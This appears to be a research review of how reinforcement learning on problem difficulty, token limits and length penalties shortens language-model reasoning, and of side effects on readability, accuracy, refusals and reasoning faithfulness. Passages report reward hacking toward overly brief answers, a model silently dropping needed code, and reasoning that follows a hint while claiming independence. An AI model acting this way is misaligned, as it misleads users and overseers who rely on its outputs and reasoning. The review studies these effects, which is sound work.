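A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems it always solves, so developers look for harder ones. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. The system generates problems for 400 kinds of task, such as sorting a list of numbers, and discards any problem on which all responses earn the same reward. Once the model solves 90% of problems at the hardest level of a task, the system adds a harder level, and it eventually drops the easiest ones. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained an average of 3.4 points in accuracy across six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 0.5 points when its original training continued with more than three times the computing power.

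Bounhar and colleagues blame such filtering for verbosity, on the premise that harder problems need longer reasoning. *ChainPrune* (2026) offers some support for this premise, finding that even the shortest correct response gets longer as problems get harder. But *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) found that the responses models actually write are longest on problems of intermediate difficulty and shorter on the hardest ones.

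The argument is also incomplete, because GRPO compares responses only with others to the same problem. Rewarding a long correct response to a hard problem makes it more likely relative to other responses to that problem, but gives no direct training signal for easy problems. Removing problems that the model always solves should also change little by itself, since their advantages were already zero. Filtering can therefore act as a hidden incentive for longer responses only if habits learned on hard problems spread to easy ones, or if the filter also removes problems that were keeping responses short.

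### Habits can spread from hard problems to easy ones

*Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of spread using problems that a model solved in every attempt at the start of training. The responses to these problems had zero advantage, so they provided no training signal. They still grew longer as the model trained on a wider set of problems, as did responses to easy test problems.

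During reinforcement learning, words such as "however" and "wait" became more common on both easy and hard test problems, especially the hard ones. These words often introduce a re-check or a new attempt. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learns to re-check its work on hard problems, where this helps, and then does so on easy problems too because the same parameters produce all its responses.

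Hard problems could plausibly make a model verbose in this way, but the evidence is a correlation. Longer responses contain more of most words, and the version of GRPO in the study divides by response length, which can itself lengthen wrong responses. A stronger test would be to train copies of one model on problems of different difficulty, keeping everything else the same.

### Training on easy or hard problems alone

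In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers sorted mathematics problems by how often Qwen2.5-Math solved them in eight attempts, then trained separate copies of the model on the easy, medium and hard groups. Training on easy problems led to shorter responses.

They also examined the model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that accompany particular kinds of text. Easy problems strengthened features linked to direct calculation and concise answers, and weakened features linked to deliberate reasoning. Hard problems, which the model had failed in all eight attempts, strengthened features linked to connecting phrases and other filler. Medium problems improved accuracy the most. Training on easy and medium problems together gave better results than training on the full set, so the hard problems seem to have been harmful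 overall.

However, hard problems do not always teach a model to write more. When the researchers trained on a single hard problem at a time, some rewarded responses were lucky shortcuts. In one, the model answered a geometry question with "40" and no reasoning. A rare correct response gets a very large advantage, so GRPO strongly reinforces such a guess.

Fatemi and colleagues varied the difficulty of the training problems for models that already reasoned at length. They chose three sets of four AIME 2024 problems, which the model solved in 37.5%, 25% and 16% of attempts before training. Responses became shorter as accuracy rose on every set, with both PPO and GRPO.

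An article by their company, Wand AI, adds a harder set, making four in total, with success rates of 37.5%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. Responses shortened fastest on the easier sets but grew longer on the hardest. This is the most direct evidence that difficulty can decide whether a reasoning model's responses grow or shrink, but it comes from very few problems. Each set has only four, and neighbouring sets in the paper share two of them.

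Fatemi and colleagues use their theorem about PPO's loss to explain both why responses shortened and why they grew on the hardest set. The shortening has a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on the loss. *ShorterBetter* found that R1-Distill models, the family used here, tend to write more when they get a problem wrong. Any training that favours correct responses should therefore shorten these models' responses, as long as the model sometimes succeeds. This effect is much weaker at a success rate of 6.25%, because about 60% of groups of eight responses contain no correct one. That explains why the shortening would stop on the hardest set, but not why responses grew.

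### Eight problems in a second phase

Based on these results, Fatemi and colleagues propose training in two phases. The first uses hard problems to improve the model's ability, even though responses may grow longer. The second aims to make them concise by training on a few problems that the model occasionally solves.

They treated existing R1-Distill models as having completed the first phase. For the second, they trained these models with PPO on eight problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset, for fewer than 60 steps. Each cell gives accuracy, with the average length in tokens in brackets:

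| Benchmark | 1.5B, before | 1.5B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2% (4,842) | 81.0% (1,965) | 92.9% (3,718) | 90.3% (2,041) |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% (12,104) | 30.0% (6,752) | 53.3% (10,510) | 51.7% (6,632) |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% (7,847) | 69.4% (2,936) | 89.4% (5,674) | 88.1% (3,220) |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% (2,597) | 53.1% (821) | 50.7% (1,093) | 58.1% (701) |
| Average | 57.0% (6,848) | 58.4% (3,119) | 71.6% (5,249) | 72.1% (3,149) |

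The average response length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one, which is a large effect for training on eight problems. Responses also became shorter on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions about science and engineering.

Average accuracy rose only because of MMLU-STEM. On the three mathematics benchmarks, it fell from 62.4% to 60.1% for the smaller model and from 78.5% to 76.7% for the larger. The drops on AIME and AMC amount to less than one problem each, but the smaller model lost the equivalent of 16 of the 500 problems on MATH500. Accuracy fell for both models on all three benchmarks, so chance is unlikely to explain the drops.

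The gain on MMLU-STEM may come from the model learning to finish and state its choice clearly, rather than from better reasoning about science. The reward was +1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for no boxed answer, so even a wrong boxed answer scored better than none. A model that learns to give a clear final answer will score higher on a multiple-choice test even if it knows no more than before.

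These figures also depend on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, the researchers report. Fatemi and colleagues chose checkpoints that minimised length while keeping "reasonable accuracy", apparently from results on the same benchmarks. Choosing this way makes the trade-off look better than it would on new problems. They note that other checkpoints were more accurate or more concise, so a developer who needed the lost accuracy could stop training at a different point.

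Accuracy improved clearly when the smaller model always wrote its most probable next token instead of sampling. The second phase raised its score from 70% to 81% on MATH500 and from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024. The original model did much worse without sampling, while the trained one scored the same on MATH500 either way.

The second phase also takes little compute. It took about 19 hours on one GPU for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. Wand AI estimates that the shorter responses save that much GPU time after 1,100 and 3,200 queries, respectively, assuming responses of 10,000 tokens and a GPU that handles one query at a time. Real services process many queries together, so they would need more queries to recover the training time, but that time would still be small for a widely used model.

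Fatemi and colleagues tested the two phases only separately, so it remains unclear whether a deliberately hard first phase would help or would teach habits that the second phase can't remove. To test the first phase, they took models that had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning and trained them on just four MATH problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 33% to 63%.

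### Giving moderately easy problems more weight

Bounhar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, on easier problems first. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The first stage had an unusually large share of moderately easy problems, which the model solved often but not always. They still removed problems that it solved in all 16 attempts, so their method differs from ordinary filtering mainly by keeping a larger share of easy problems.

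The second stage used harder problems from a dataset called DeepMath. In each area of mathematics, the team started from the difficulty level at which the model solved fewer than 75% of a sample, then moved to harder levels. In the tests below, the model could write up to about 42,000 tokens. The cells again give accuracy and average length:

| Benchmark | Original | After easier stage | After harder stage |
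|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3% (21,090) | 60.0% (10,604) | 70.0% (9,368) |
| Omni-MATH-Hard (olympiad problems) | 4.6% (29,642) | 35.8% (12,380) | 47.4% (11,612) |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.2% (8,882) | 63.6% (6,926) | 70.2% (6,290) |
| MATH500 | 97.6% (5,466) | 95.0% (3,575) | 95.2% (3,162) |
| GSM-Plus (school problems) | 89.1% (1,792) | 89.2% (2,124) | 89.0% (1,893) |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 38.6% (2,074) | 39.9% (2,013) | 39.5% (1,950) |
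| Average | 61.7% (11,491) | 63.9% (6,270) | 68.6% (5,712) |

Average length halved, and average accuracy rose by almost seven points. As in Fatemi and colleagues' results, the whole gain in accuracy comes from one benchmark, here Omni-MATH-Hard. Without it, the averages are 73.1%, 69.6% and 72.8%. The original model's 4.6% on that benchmark is probably a poor measure of its ability, since a weaker model with 3 billion parameters scored 35%. The original model's responses averaged nearly 30,000 tokens, so it may often have reached the length limit before it gave an answer.

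On AIME 2025, the scores correspond to 22, 18 and 21 correct answers out of 30. The easier stage therefore seems to have lowered accuracy somewhat, and the harder stage mostly restored it, but differences of three or four problems could partly be due to chance.

Bounhar and colleagues say that easy problems shorten responses because they supply most of the reward. A problem with success rate $p$ contributes $p$ to the average reward, so a set with many easy problems earns most of its reward on them. But updates depend on advantages, and these follow a different pattern. For a group of 16 responses, GRPO gives:

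| Correct responses | Average reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Total positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.94 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 of 16 | 1.00 | 0 | none | 0 |

The last column is the advantage of a correct response multiplied by the share of correct responses. A problem that the model solves 15 times out of 16 yields 15 times as much reward as one it solves once, but both have the same weight in training. Easy problems can still dominate training if there are many more of them.

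The strongest update on the hard problem makes the one correct response more likely, while on the easy problem it makes the one failure less likely. If failures on easy problems tend to be rambling, training on many easy problems will discourage rambling.

### Does writing more make an answer more certain?

Bounhar and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect verbosity without easy problems. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when an outcome is certain. Let $Y$ be the answer that the model will eventually give to a prompt $x$, and let $y_{\le t}$ be the first $t$ tokens of its response. Then

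$$H(Y \mid x, y_{\le t+1}) \le H(Y \mid x, y_{\le t})$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answer once the tokens so far are known, averaged over the responses the model might write. Seeing one more token can't make the final answer harder to predict on average. Bounhar and colleagues infer that a model can reduce its uncertainty by writing more, even if the extra text is empty, and that a reward which ignores length gives it a systematic incentive to do so.

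The inequality is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The two sides are equal when the new token carries no information about the answer, so adding uninformative text doesn't reduce uncertainty. In addition, entropy measures how predictable the model's answer is, whether right or wrong, while the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

Suppose a model will answer a question correctly with probability 0.6 and otherwise give one particular wrong answer. The entropy is 0.97 bits. The model then writes a sentence that reveals which answer it has settled on. The entropy drops to zero, but the model is still right only 60% of the time. The same holds for any next token:

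$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(Y \text{ is correct} \mid x, y_{\le t+1})\big] = P(Y \text{ is correct} \mid x, y_{\le t})$$

The average on the left is over the tokens the policy might write next. Some raise the chance of a correct answer and others lower it, and for a fixed policy these changes cancel out. The uncertainty also reaches zero in every response once the model has written its answer, whether that takes 100 tokens or 10,000.

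Longer reasoning can still make a model more accurate, and training would then favour it, but this does not reward padding. Bounhar and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the shortening but did not explain it theoretically.

### Was it the problems or the token limit?

Bounhar and colleagues stopped every response at 16,384 tokens in both stages of training. A response without an answer by then received no reward, so the limit worked as a length penalty, like DLER's. It cut off more than 15% of responses at the start of training. The model scored about 33% on AIME 2025 under this limit, compared with 73.3% when it could write up to 42,000 tokens, so finishing sooner could raise its score substantially.

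The pattern of shortening fits this explanation well. AIME 2025 and Omni-MATH-Hard, the two benchmarks on which the original model's average response exceeded the limit, account for 86% of the total reduction. On GSM-Plus, the easiest mathematics benchmark, responses became 19% longer after the stage that emphasised easy problems. If easy problems had taught the model to answer easy questions briefly, those responses should have become shorter.

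The limit may not fully explain the reduction, though. Responses on MATH500 shrank by 42%, although they had averaged only about a third of the limit. The model may have learned to be brief on long problems and then become brief on others too. Wu and colleagues believe that re-checking spreads similarly, but in the other direction. The easier problems may also have contributed.

The results of the harder stage fit less well with the claim that easy problems caused the shortening. If hard problems make responses longer, the average should have risen in that stage, but it fell from 6,270 tokens to 5,712. The team later trained a model with 30 billion parameters, whose results are on the *Frugal-Thinking* code page from MBZUAI, the team's university. That model's average length fell only from 9,946 tokens to 9,537 in the easier stage, then to 7,326 in the harder stage, so about 84% of the shortening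 happened during training on harder problems.

A run with the same limit and fewer easy problems would separate the two causes, but Bounhar and colleagues don't report one. The closest substitute comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Their own method also uses easy problems. When all 32 responses to a problem are correct, it sets a cutoff three standard deviations above their average length and truncates any response that exceeds it. If 31 responses have 1,000 tokens and one has 5,000, the cutoff is about 3,200 tokens. The long response loses its answer and therefore its reward, and gets an advantage of −5.6, which strongly discourages such responses. Without the cutoff, the model would have learned nothing from this problem.

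To measure the effect of this method, they removed it and kept the token limit and the rest of the training. On AIME 2024, the results were:

| Version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.0% | 15,498 |
| Trained without cutting off long correct responses | 51.5% | 6,879 |
| Trained with the full method | 52.2% | 5,151 |

Most of the reduction therefore came from ordinary training under a limit, which made responses 56% shorter without any special use of easy problems. Bounhar and colleagues' results on AIME 2025 showed the same percentage reduction. The match is partly a coincidence, since the models and limits differ, but the result shows that a reduction this large doesn't require extra easy problems. Cutting off long correct responses added a smaller reduction, with almost no loss of accuracy.

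Fatemi and colleagues' second phase has a milder version of the same problem. They limited responses to 20,000 tokens. A response that reached the limit without a boxed answer earned −1, while a finished response with a wrong answer earned −0.5. The larger penalty for reaching the limit could have caused some of the shortening.

Easy problems and a token limit may also combine to shorten responses. If every response to a hard problem runs past the limit, all of them get a reward of zero and the model learns nothing from being cut off. If 15 responses to an easier problem finish correctly and one runs past the limit, that one gets an advantage of −3.87. With easier problems, the limit can therefore discourage long responses more often. Bounhar and colleagues mention the limited space as part of their explanation. DLER likewise blames easy problems for making responses too short under a tight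 limit, but treats this as a fault to correct.

For now, it is reasonable to claim only that reinforcement learning under a token limit, on problems that a verbose model sometimes solves, can halve the length of its responses with a small loss of mathematical accuracy. How much the extra easy problems contribute is unknown. Four training runs could show this, with and without the easy problems under both a tight and a loose limit, but no one has reported them yet.

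### Larger models and other subjects

The effect was weaker in the larger model. The 30-billion-parameter model's average response length over the six benchmarks fell by 26%, although the team's project page describes both models' solutions as nearly twice as short. The team's efficiency-adjusted scores, which combine accuracy and length, imply a reduction of about 30% on AIME 2025. The model's accuracy on that test was 86.7% before and after training, but its accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 70.7% to 65.7%.

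Wu and colleagues obtained a larger reduction with a model of similar size. With the limit and their method together, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's responses to AIME 2024 shrank from 10,299 tokens to 4,151, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 72.4% to 73.2%. This makes it unlikely that such training works only on small models, but it doesn't show whether the mixture of problems matters at this scale.

Training a model to solve mathematics problems concisely can also shorten its responses to programming problems. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, and it used 38% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, while its accuracy rose from 31.8% to 34.8%. Bounhar and colleagues' smaller model also gave shorter responses to science questions, but its responses to the instruction-following test hardly changed in length.

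Other two-stage methods provide little evidence about whether the choice of problems affects response length. In their second stage, Song and Zheng switched from a mixture of 59,000 problems to about 8,000 from the MATH dataset. The new problems may have helped shorten responses, but Song and Zheng also began rewarding short responses at that stage.

All these experiments trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Requests for a letter or a summary have no obvious success rate that would show which ones are easy, so a developer would need another way to choose the training prompts. Wu and colleagues expect that agents, which plan and use tools over many steps, may pick up similar habits, such as making needless tool calls, but they have not tested this. They also doubt that public datasets can improve the strongest reasoning models much further, because these models already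 give nearly the same response to such problems each time, which leaves few differences for reinforcement learning to reward.

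## What else changes when models are trained to be brief?

A length penalty is also a proxy, because it only counts tokens, while its designer wants to save computing power and readers' time. A model can lower the count by cutting padding, but also by dropping words that make a sentence easy to read or steps the task needs. Most experiments on shortening responses checked accuracy in mathematics, which would reveal few of these losses.

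### Dense sentences

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected text from 14 language models in three settings. Twelve of the models held a total of 120 casual conversations with a simulated user on topics such as learning the guitar. Nine recent large models (four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5) fixed bugs in five public code repositories and discussed the changes with a simulated owner. All 14 models wrote essays on seven school assignments, and the researchers compared these 980 essays with 2,934 high-scoring ones by American students in grades 6 to 12.

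They then counted features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading. Most of them also save words:

| Feature | Example from the paper | An easier wording |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | the job that you hate |
| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" | put it in the calendar |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "this asymmetry bites" | this asymmetry causes a problem |
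| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | a program that writes soundtracks for horror movies |
| Related words far apart | "had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims" | had claims for water, mold or structural damage, or on its insurance |
| Rare word combination | "reader-patience budget" | the reader's patience |

In the essays, all nine large models used more rare word combinations and more lifeless subjects of this kind than the students did. In conversation, most of the models' text also had more stacked nouns, more clauses without "that" and longer distances between related words than film and television subtitles, which served as the human comparison. These comparisons are imperfect because an adult professional would probably also use rarer word combinations than a schoolchild, and film dialogue is simpler than most written advice.

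The second comparison avoids this problem by keeping the content the same. Clark and colleagues used a translation model to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English. If a feature became less common after translation, the original model had used it where another wording was available. Rare word combinations, verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that" nearly all became less common in the large models' text. Clauses with "that" became more common, which suggests that the models had been leaving out an optional word.

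Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording in any text, so it accounts for some of this drop. But text from the two Llama models and from the base and instruction-trained versions of Olmo changed much less, so translation alone can't explain all of it. The effects were also weaker in the essays, where the distance between related words stayed the same or grew slightly after translation, and stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models.

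Differences between models suggest that later stages of training matter. Within the Olmo family, the effects grew from the base model to the instruction-trained model to the reasoning model, which resembled the large commercial models. The trend can also reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons on these measures, and in eight of them the gap was too large to be explained by chance variation between conversations.

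Clark and colleagues measured the text but did not test readers. The closest evidence about readers comes from Wang, Bilal and Zaman's analysis of 2025 conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini. They estimated density as the ratio of content words to function words such as "the" and "of". In conversations about money, density by itself had no significant association with repeated prompts or requests for clarification. This ratio misses most of the features in the table, and the models were older, but the result is a reason not to assume that dense text always causes readers trouble.

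### A length penalty that changes grammar

To test whether pressure for brevity could produce such text, Clark and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into single English sentences. A description might list a man as the sender, the kids as the recipients and a book as the thing mailed. The model can then write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids". Both are correct, but the first is one token shorter. The reward was 1 for a correct, properly formatted sentence and 0 otherwise, minus $\lambda$ for every token.

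The training used Dr. GRPO, so dividing by response length or by the standard deviation could not distort the penalty. For two correct variants of a sentence, the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty becomes

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{short})}{\pi^*(\text{long})} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})} + \frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of tokens saved. Suppose the original model uses both variants equally often and they differ by one token. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in the experiment, the best policy picks the shorter one 56% of the time at $\lambda = 0.01$, 68% at 0.03 and 92% at 0.1. With $\beta = 0$, nothing offsets the saving, so even a tiny penalty keeps pushing towards the shorter variant for as long as training lasts.

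The results followed this pattern. With the KL penalty, the preference for shorter variants rose gradually as $\lambda$ grew. Without it, every run with a length penalty ended up almost always using the shorter variant. In the two kinds of clause where "that" is optional, the models left it out more than 98% of the time. People use both forms, and are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

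The habit partly spread to constructions that the training never targeted. The models also began to prefer omitting "that" in phrases such as "sure that" and "so that". Among four less similar constructions, their preference changed in only one. Models trained without the KL penalty came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house". Their choice between active and passive sentences did not shift, nor did their choice between "to" and "in order to", although the shorter form would usually have saved two tokens. The fourth test, "all the cookies" against "all of the cookies", could show little effect because the original model already preferred the shorter form.

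### From one small experiment to commercial models

This experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar when nobody has asked for dense writing. It is much weaker evidence that length penalties made commercial models hard to read, because its short variants are ordinary English. "He mailed the kids a book" is no harder to read than the longer version. The training also included only one of the features in the table, the missing "that".

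The runs without any length penalty also weaken the case. When Clark and colleagues removed both penalties, the share of short variants ended anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. The length penalty determined which variant became dominant, but a model can lose the variety of human usage without any pressure for brevity, as long as the reward ignores style and nothing holds the policy near its starting point.

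Clark and colleagues fairly describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They suggest that training on mathematics and code rewards dense language because it checks results without involving human readers. Companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to test this. A length penalty might apply to hidden reasoning, to the answer or to both, and a habit learned in one may not carry over to the other. A stronger test would train a larger model on ordinary requests with and without a length penalty, then measure how quickly and accurately people understand each version's answers.

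### Shortcuts

In early 2026, two researchers looked for other side effects by training Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics problems. They used Arora and Zanette's reward, which penalises length only in correct responses. The strongest training cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held steady, but they tried each problem only once per saved version of the model, so they could have missed a loss of a few points.

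They then gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one spelling mistake, "independant", and asked it to count the errors. The original model worked through the text word by word and was right in 94% of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with the length penalty, accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the wrong responses, the model had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no errors. When the researchers told it to work step by step, it went back to checking individual words.

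The drop is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but it comes from one text with one mistake. The researchers also compared the trained model with the original, not with one trained for equally long without the penalty, so some of the drop may come from training on mathematics. The shortcut looks like an effect of pressure for brevity. The model took it at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed its plan as well as its wording.

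The coding test included that missing comparison. In each task, Qwen3-4B had to move one function out of a class (a unit of code that groups related functions) and return the complete revised program. The researchers used 50 attempts per task to compare the original model, a version trained without a length penalty and a version trained with a strong one. On two tasks, the strongly penalised model did much worse. It usually wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped where the old function had been, leaving out the functions that should have followed.

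None of the missing functions needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later function did need an edit, the model's performance recovered fully. They conclude that the model did the essential work and skipped only the copying. Even so, a user who pasted the result over the original file would lose working code. The omission was also hard to anticipate, because a language model could not detect it from the reasoning.

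The side effects did not show up everywhere. Another language model compared how versions trained with and without the penalty answered 100 real user requests, and found almost no difference in confident false statements, confusion, hostile tone or the amount of information. A sample of 100 could miss a small change, but the result makes a large general decline in Qwen3-4B's answers unlikely.

### Blunter refusals

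The researchers also sent the models 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception. They sorted the responses into full help, help with a warning, refusals with an explanation and blunt refusals. Blunt refusals became more common and refusals with an explanation less common in Qwen3-4B, Nemotron-Nano-8B and the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model that Arora and Zanette had trained. The share of requests that the models helped with changed only slightly, rising in some models and falling in others.

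The penalty therefore changed how the models refused more than how often they refused. A blunt refusal is the shortest safe response, and it may be good enough for an obvious request to commit fraud. It is less useful to someone with a legitimate question about how a scam works, because it doesn't explain how to rephrase the request.

### Does the reasoning still admit what influenced the answer?

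Developers read a model's reasoning partly to find out why it gave an answer. Reasoning is called faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. In one test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

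Arora and Zanette concluded that a length penalty makes reasoning less faithful. The 2026 study, which used 5,000 questions, found the opposite in all three models it examined. The results differ mainly because the teams measured faithfulness differently. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention counted. The later study had a language model judge whether the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer.

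If a model writes that the professor prefers B, adds that it should work the problem out independently, and then chooses B, the keyword search counts the response as faithful, but the later study's stricter measure does not. When the 2026 researchers applied both measures to the models Arora and Zanette trained, the keyword search mostly reproduced the original results, while the stricter measure showed faithfulness rising with the penalty. The position of the hint in the prompt also changed the results considerably.

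The stricter measure better reflects honesty, because a model that claims its answer is independent of the hint and then follows the hint is misleading. But a mere mention of the hint can still be useful, since it alerts readers to a possible influence. Both measures cover only the questions on which the model switched its answer, and training may change which questions those are. Some switches would have happened by chance without a hint, and in those cases reasoning that omits the hint is accurate.

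The change in length left about 59% of the increase in faithfulness unexplained, and among responses of similar length, those from the penalised models were still more often faithful. The researchers did not find the cause. The reward applied only to correct solutions of mathematics problems, which contained no hints for the models to admit using. The study tested only small models, and the pattern could reverse under stronger penalties, because very short reasoning was less faithful than reasoning of moderate length.

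### Do short answers contain more errors?

Correcting a false assumption in a question usually takes more words than accepting it. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with questions based on real and satirical news. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. No such plan existed, but some models named a country and invented details.

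Instructions such as "Answer the question briefly" made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. The other six showed no significant change. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave too little room for the explanation needed to reject a false claim. They tested only the effect of instructions, so a model trained to be brief might still learn to use its few words to correct the claim.

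Shorter answers can be more accurate for open questions that don't contain a false assumption. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at different lengths and checked each factual claim. About 94.5% of the claims were correct at around 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of other subjects, such as viruses, accuracy fell less, from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

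When the researchers put a false fact in the first sentence, 91.2% of later claims were correct, compared with 90.8% without it, so early mistakes did not cause the decline. They conclude that the model starts with the facts it knows best and has to use less certain ones as the answer grows. A short biography therefore has a lower share of errors partly because it leaves out obscure details, many of which are true.

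*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. Asking large models for brief responses raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points, while small models lost about three. But this result covers only 115 of 1,485 problems, and Hakim selected those 115 because large models had done worse on them than small ones. Large models would probably have improved on such problems after almost any change to the prompt. The benefit also disappeared on BoolQ, a set of reading-comprehension questions, where the gap between small and large models widened slightly. When Hakim asked for only the final answer, accuracy fell for models of both sizes.

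### Rewarding accuracy can remove information

Rewarding factual accuracy can make answers less informative. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer a reward of 1 if every factual claim in it was supported, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right. An answer with five claims then gets the reward 59% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 12% of the time. To encourage detail, the team subtracted up to 0.2 from the reward for answers with little information, but in this example that is less than half of the shorter answer's average advantage of 0.47.

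The table shows results for their two models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, before and after training with a reward that also checked a summary of the reasoning. The last column is the number of claims per answer multiplied by the share that were correct.

| Model and benchmark | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, questions about a supplied document | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
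| MiMo, FactScore (biographies) | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo, LongFact (varied topics) | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| Qwen3, questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3, FactScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen3, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

In five of the six cases, the answers lost correct claims as well as false ones. The exception is Qwen3-4B's biographies, where most of the original claims had been wrong. The number of claims on FactScore fell partly because the trained models declined to answer roughly 20% to 30% of the questions. Wang, Yang and colleagues call the overly brief answers reward hacking. Rewarding the models for making as many claims as the original model restored detail, but it gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they tried.

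Fewer correct claims do not always make an answer worse, because some may have been irrelevant. A reward for accuracy does not always remove information either. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, warn that such rewards can produce much shorter answers, but their own comparison, averaged over six benchmarks, shows a different problem:

| Reward for Llama-3.1-8B | Share correct | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Preferred to the original model's answers |
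|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Training with the accuracy reward alone increased correct claims, but a language model acting as judge rated the answers lower. Some of the added facts were irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes gave one relevant fact and then many correct statements about immigration law.

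The formula may explain why these answers kept their detail. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues divided the number of correct claims by the total number of claims plus one. A single correct claim therefore scores 0.5, while 20 correct claims score 0.95. They added the one to avoid dividing by zero, but it also rewards longer answers.

A reward for correctness can shorten answers in other settings too. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text, and found that an accuracy reward alone led to short and often incomplete responses. To counter this, it penalised wrong responses shorter than the shortest correct one in the same group.

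Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, studied rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of points that a good answer should cover. Models trained with these rewards covered more points but added unnecessary and false material. When the team also rewarded answers in which each part was both necessary and correct, the answers became shorter while covering a similar number of points. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, the new answers beat the original model's 74.1% of the time, up from 22.1% with the coverage reward alone. The new reward targeted errors as well as padding, so the improvement can't be credited to brevity alone.

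## How can one tell whether a correction worked?

After a developer adds a length penalty, responses may be shorter and accuracy nearly unchanged, but the model may still have become worse in other ways, such as sounding more confident when it is wrong.

### Measures of length and accuracy

Average length is the easiest measure to compute, but it falls whether a model drops padding, skips necessary steps or stops before solving hard problems. Long responses also dominate the average. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on each of nine easy problems and 31,000 on a hard one, for an average of 4,000. Cutting the hard response to 11,000 tokens halves the average without removing any padding from the other nine.

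Accuracy at a fixed budget is the share of problems a model answers correctly within a set number of tokens. The choice of budget can change which model scores higher. On AIME 2025, with about 16,000 tokens, the model that Bounhar and colleagues trained on easier problems scored about 70%, compared with 33% for the original. With 42,000 tokens, it scored 60%, compared with 73% for the original. A larger budget should not lower the trained model's score, so part of the difference is probably due to chance. Bounhar and colleagues tested at four budgets, which shows whether a result depends on the limit.

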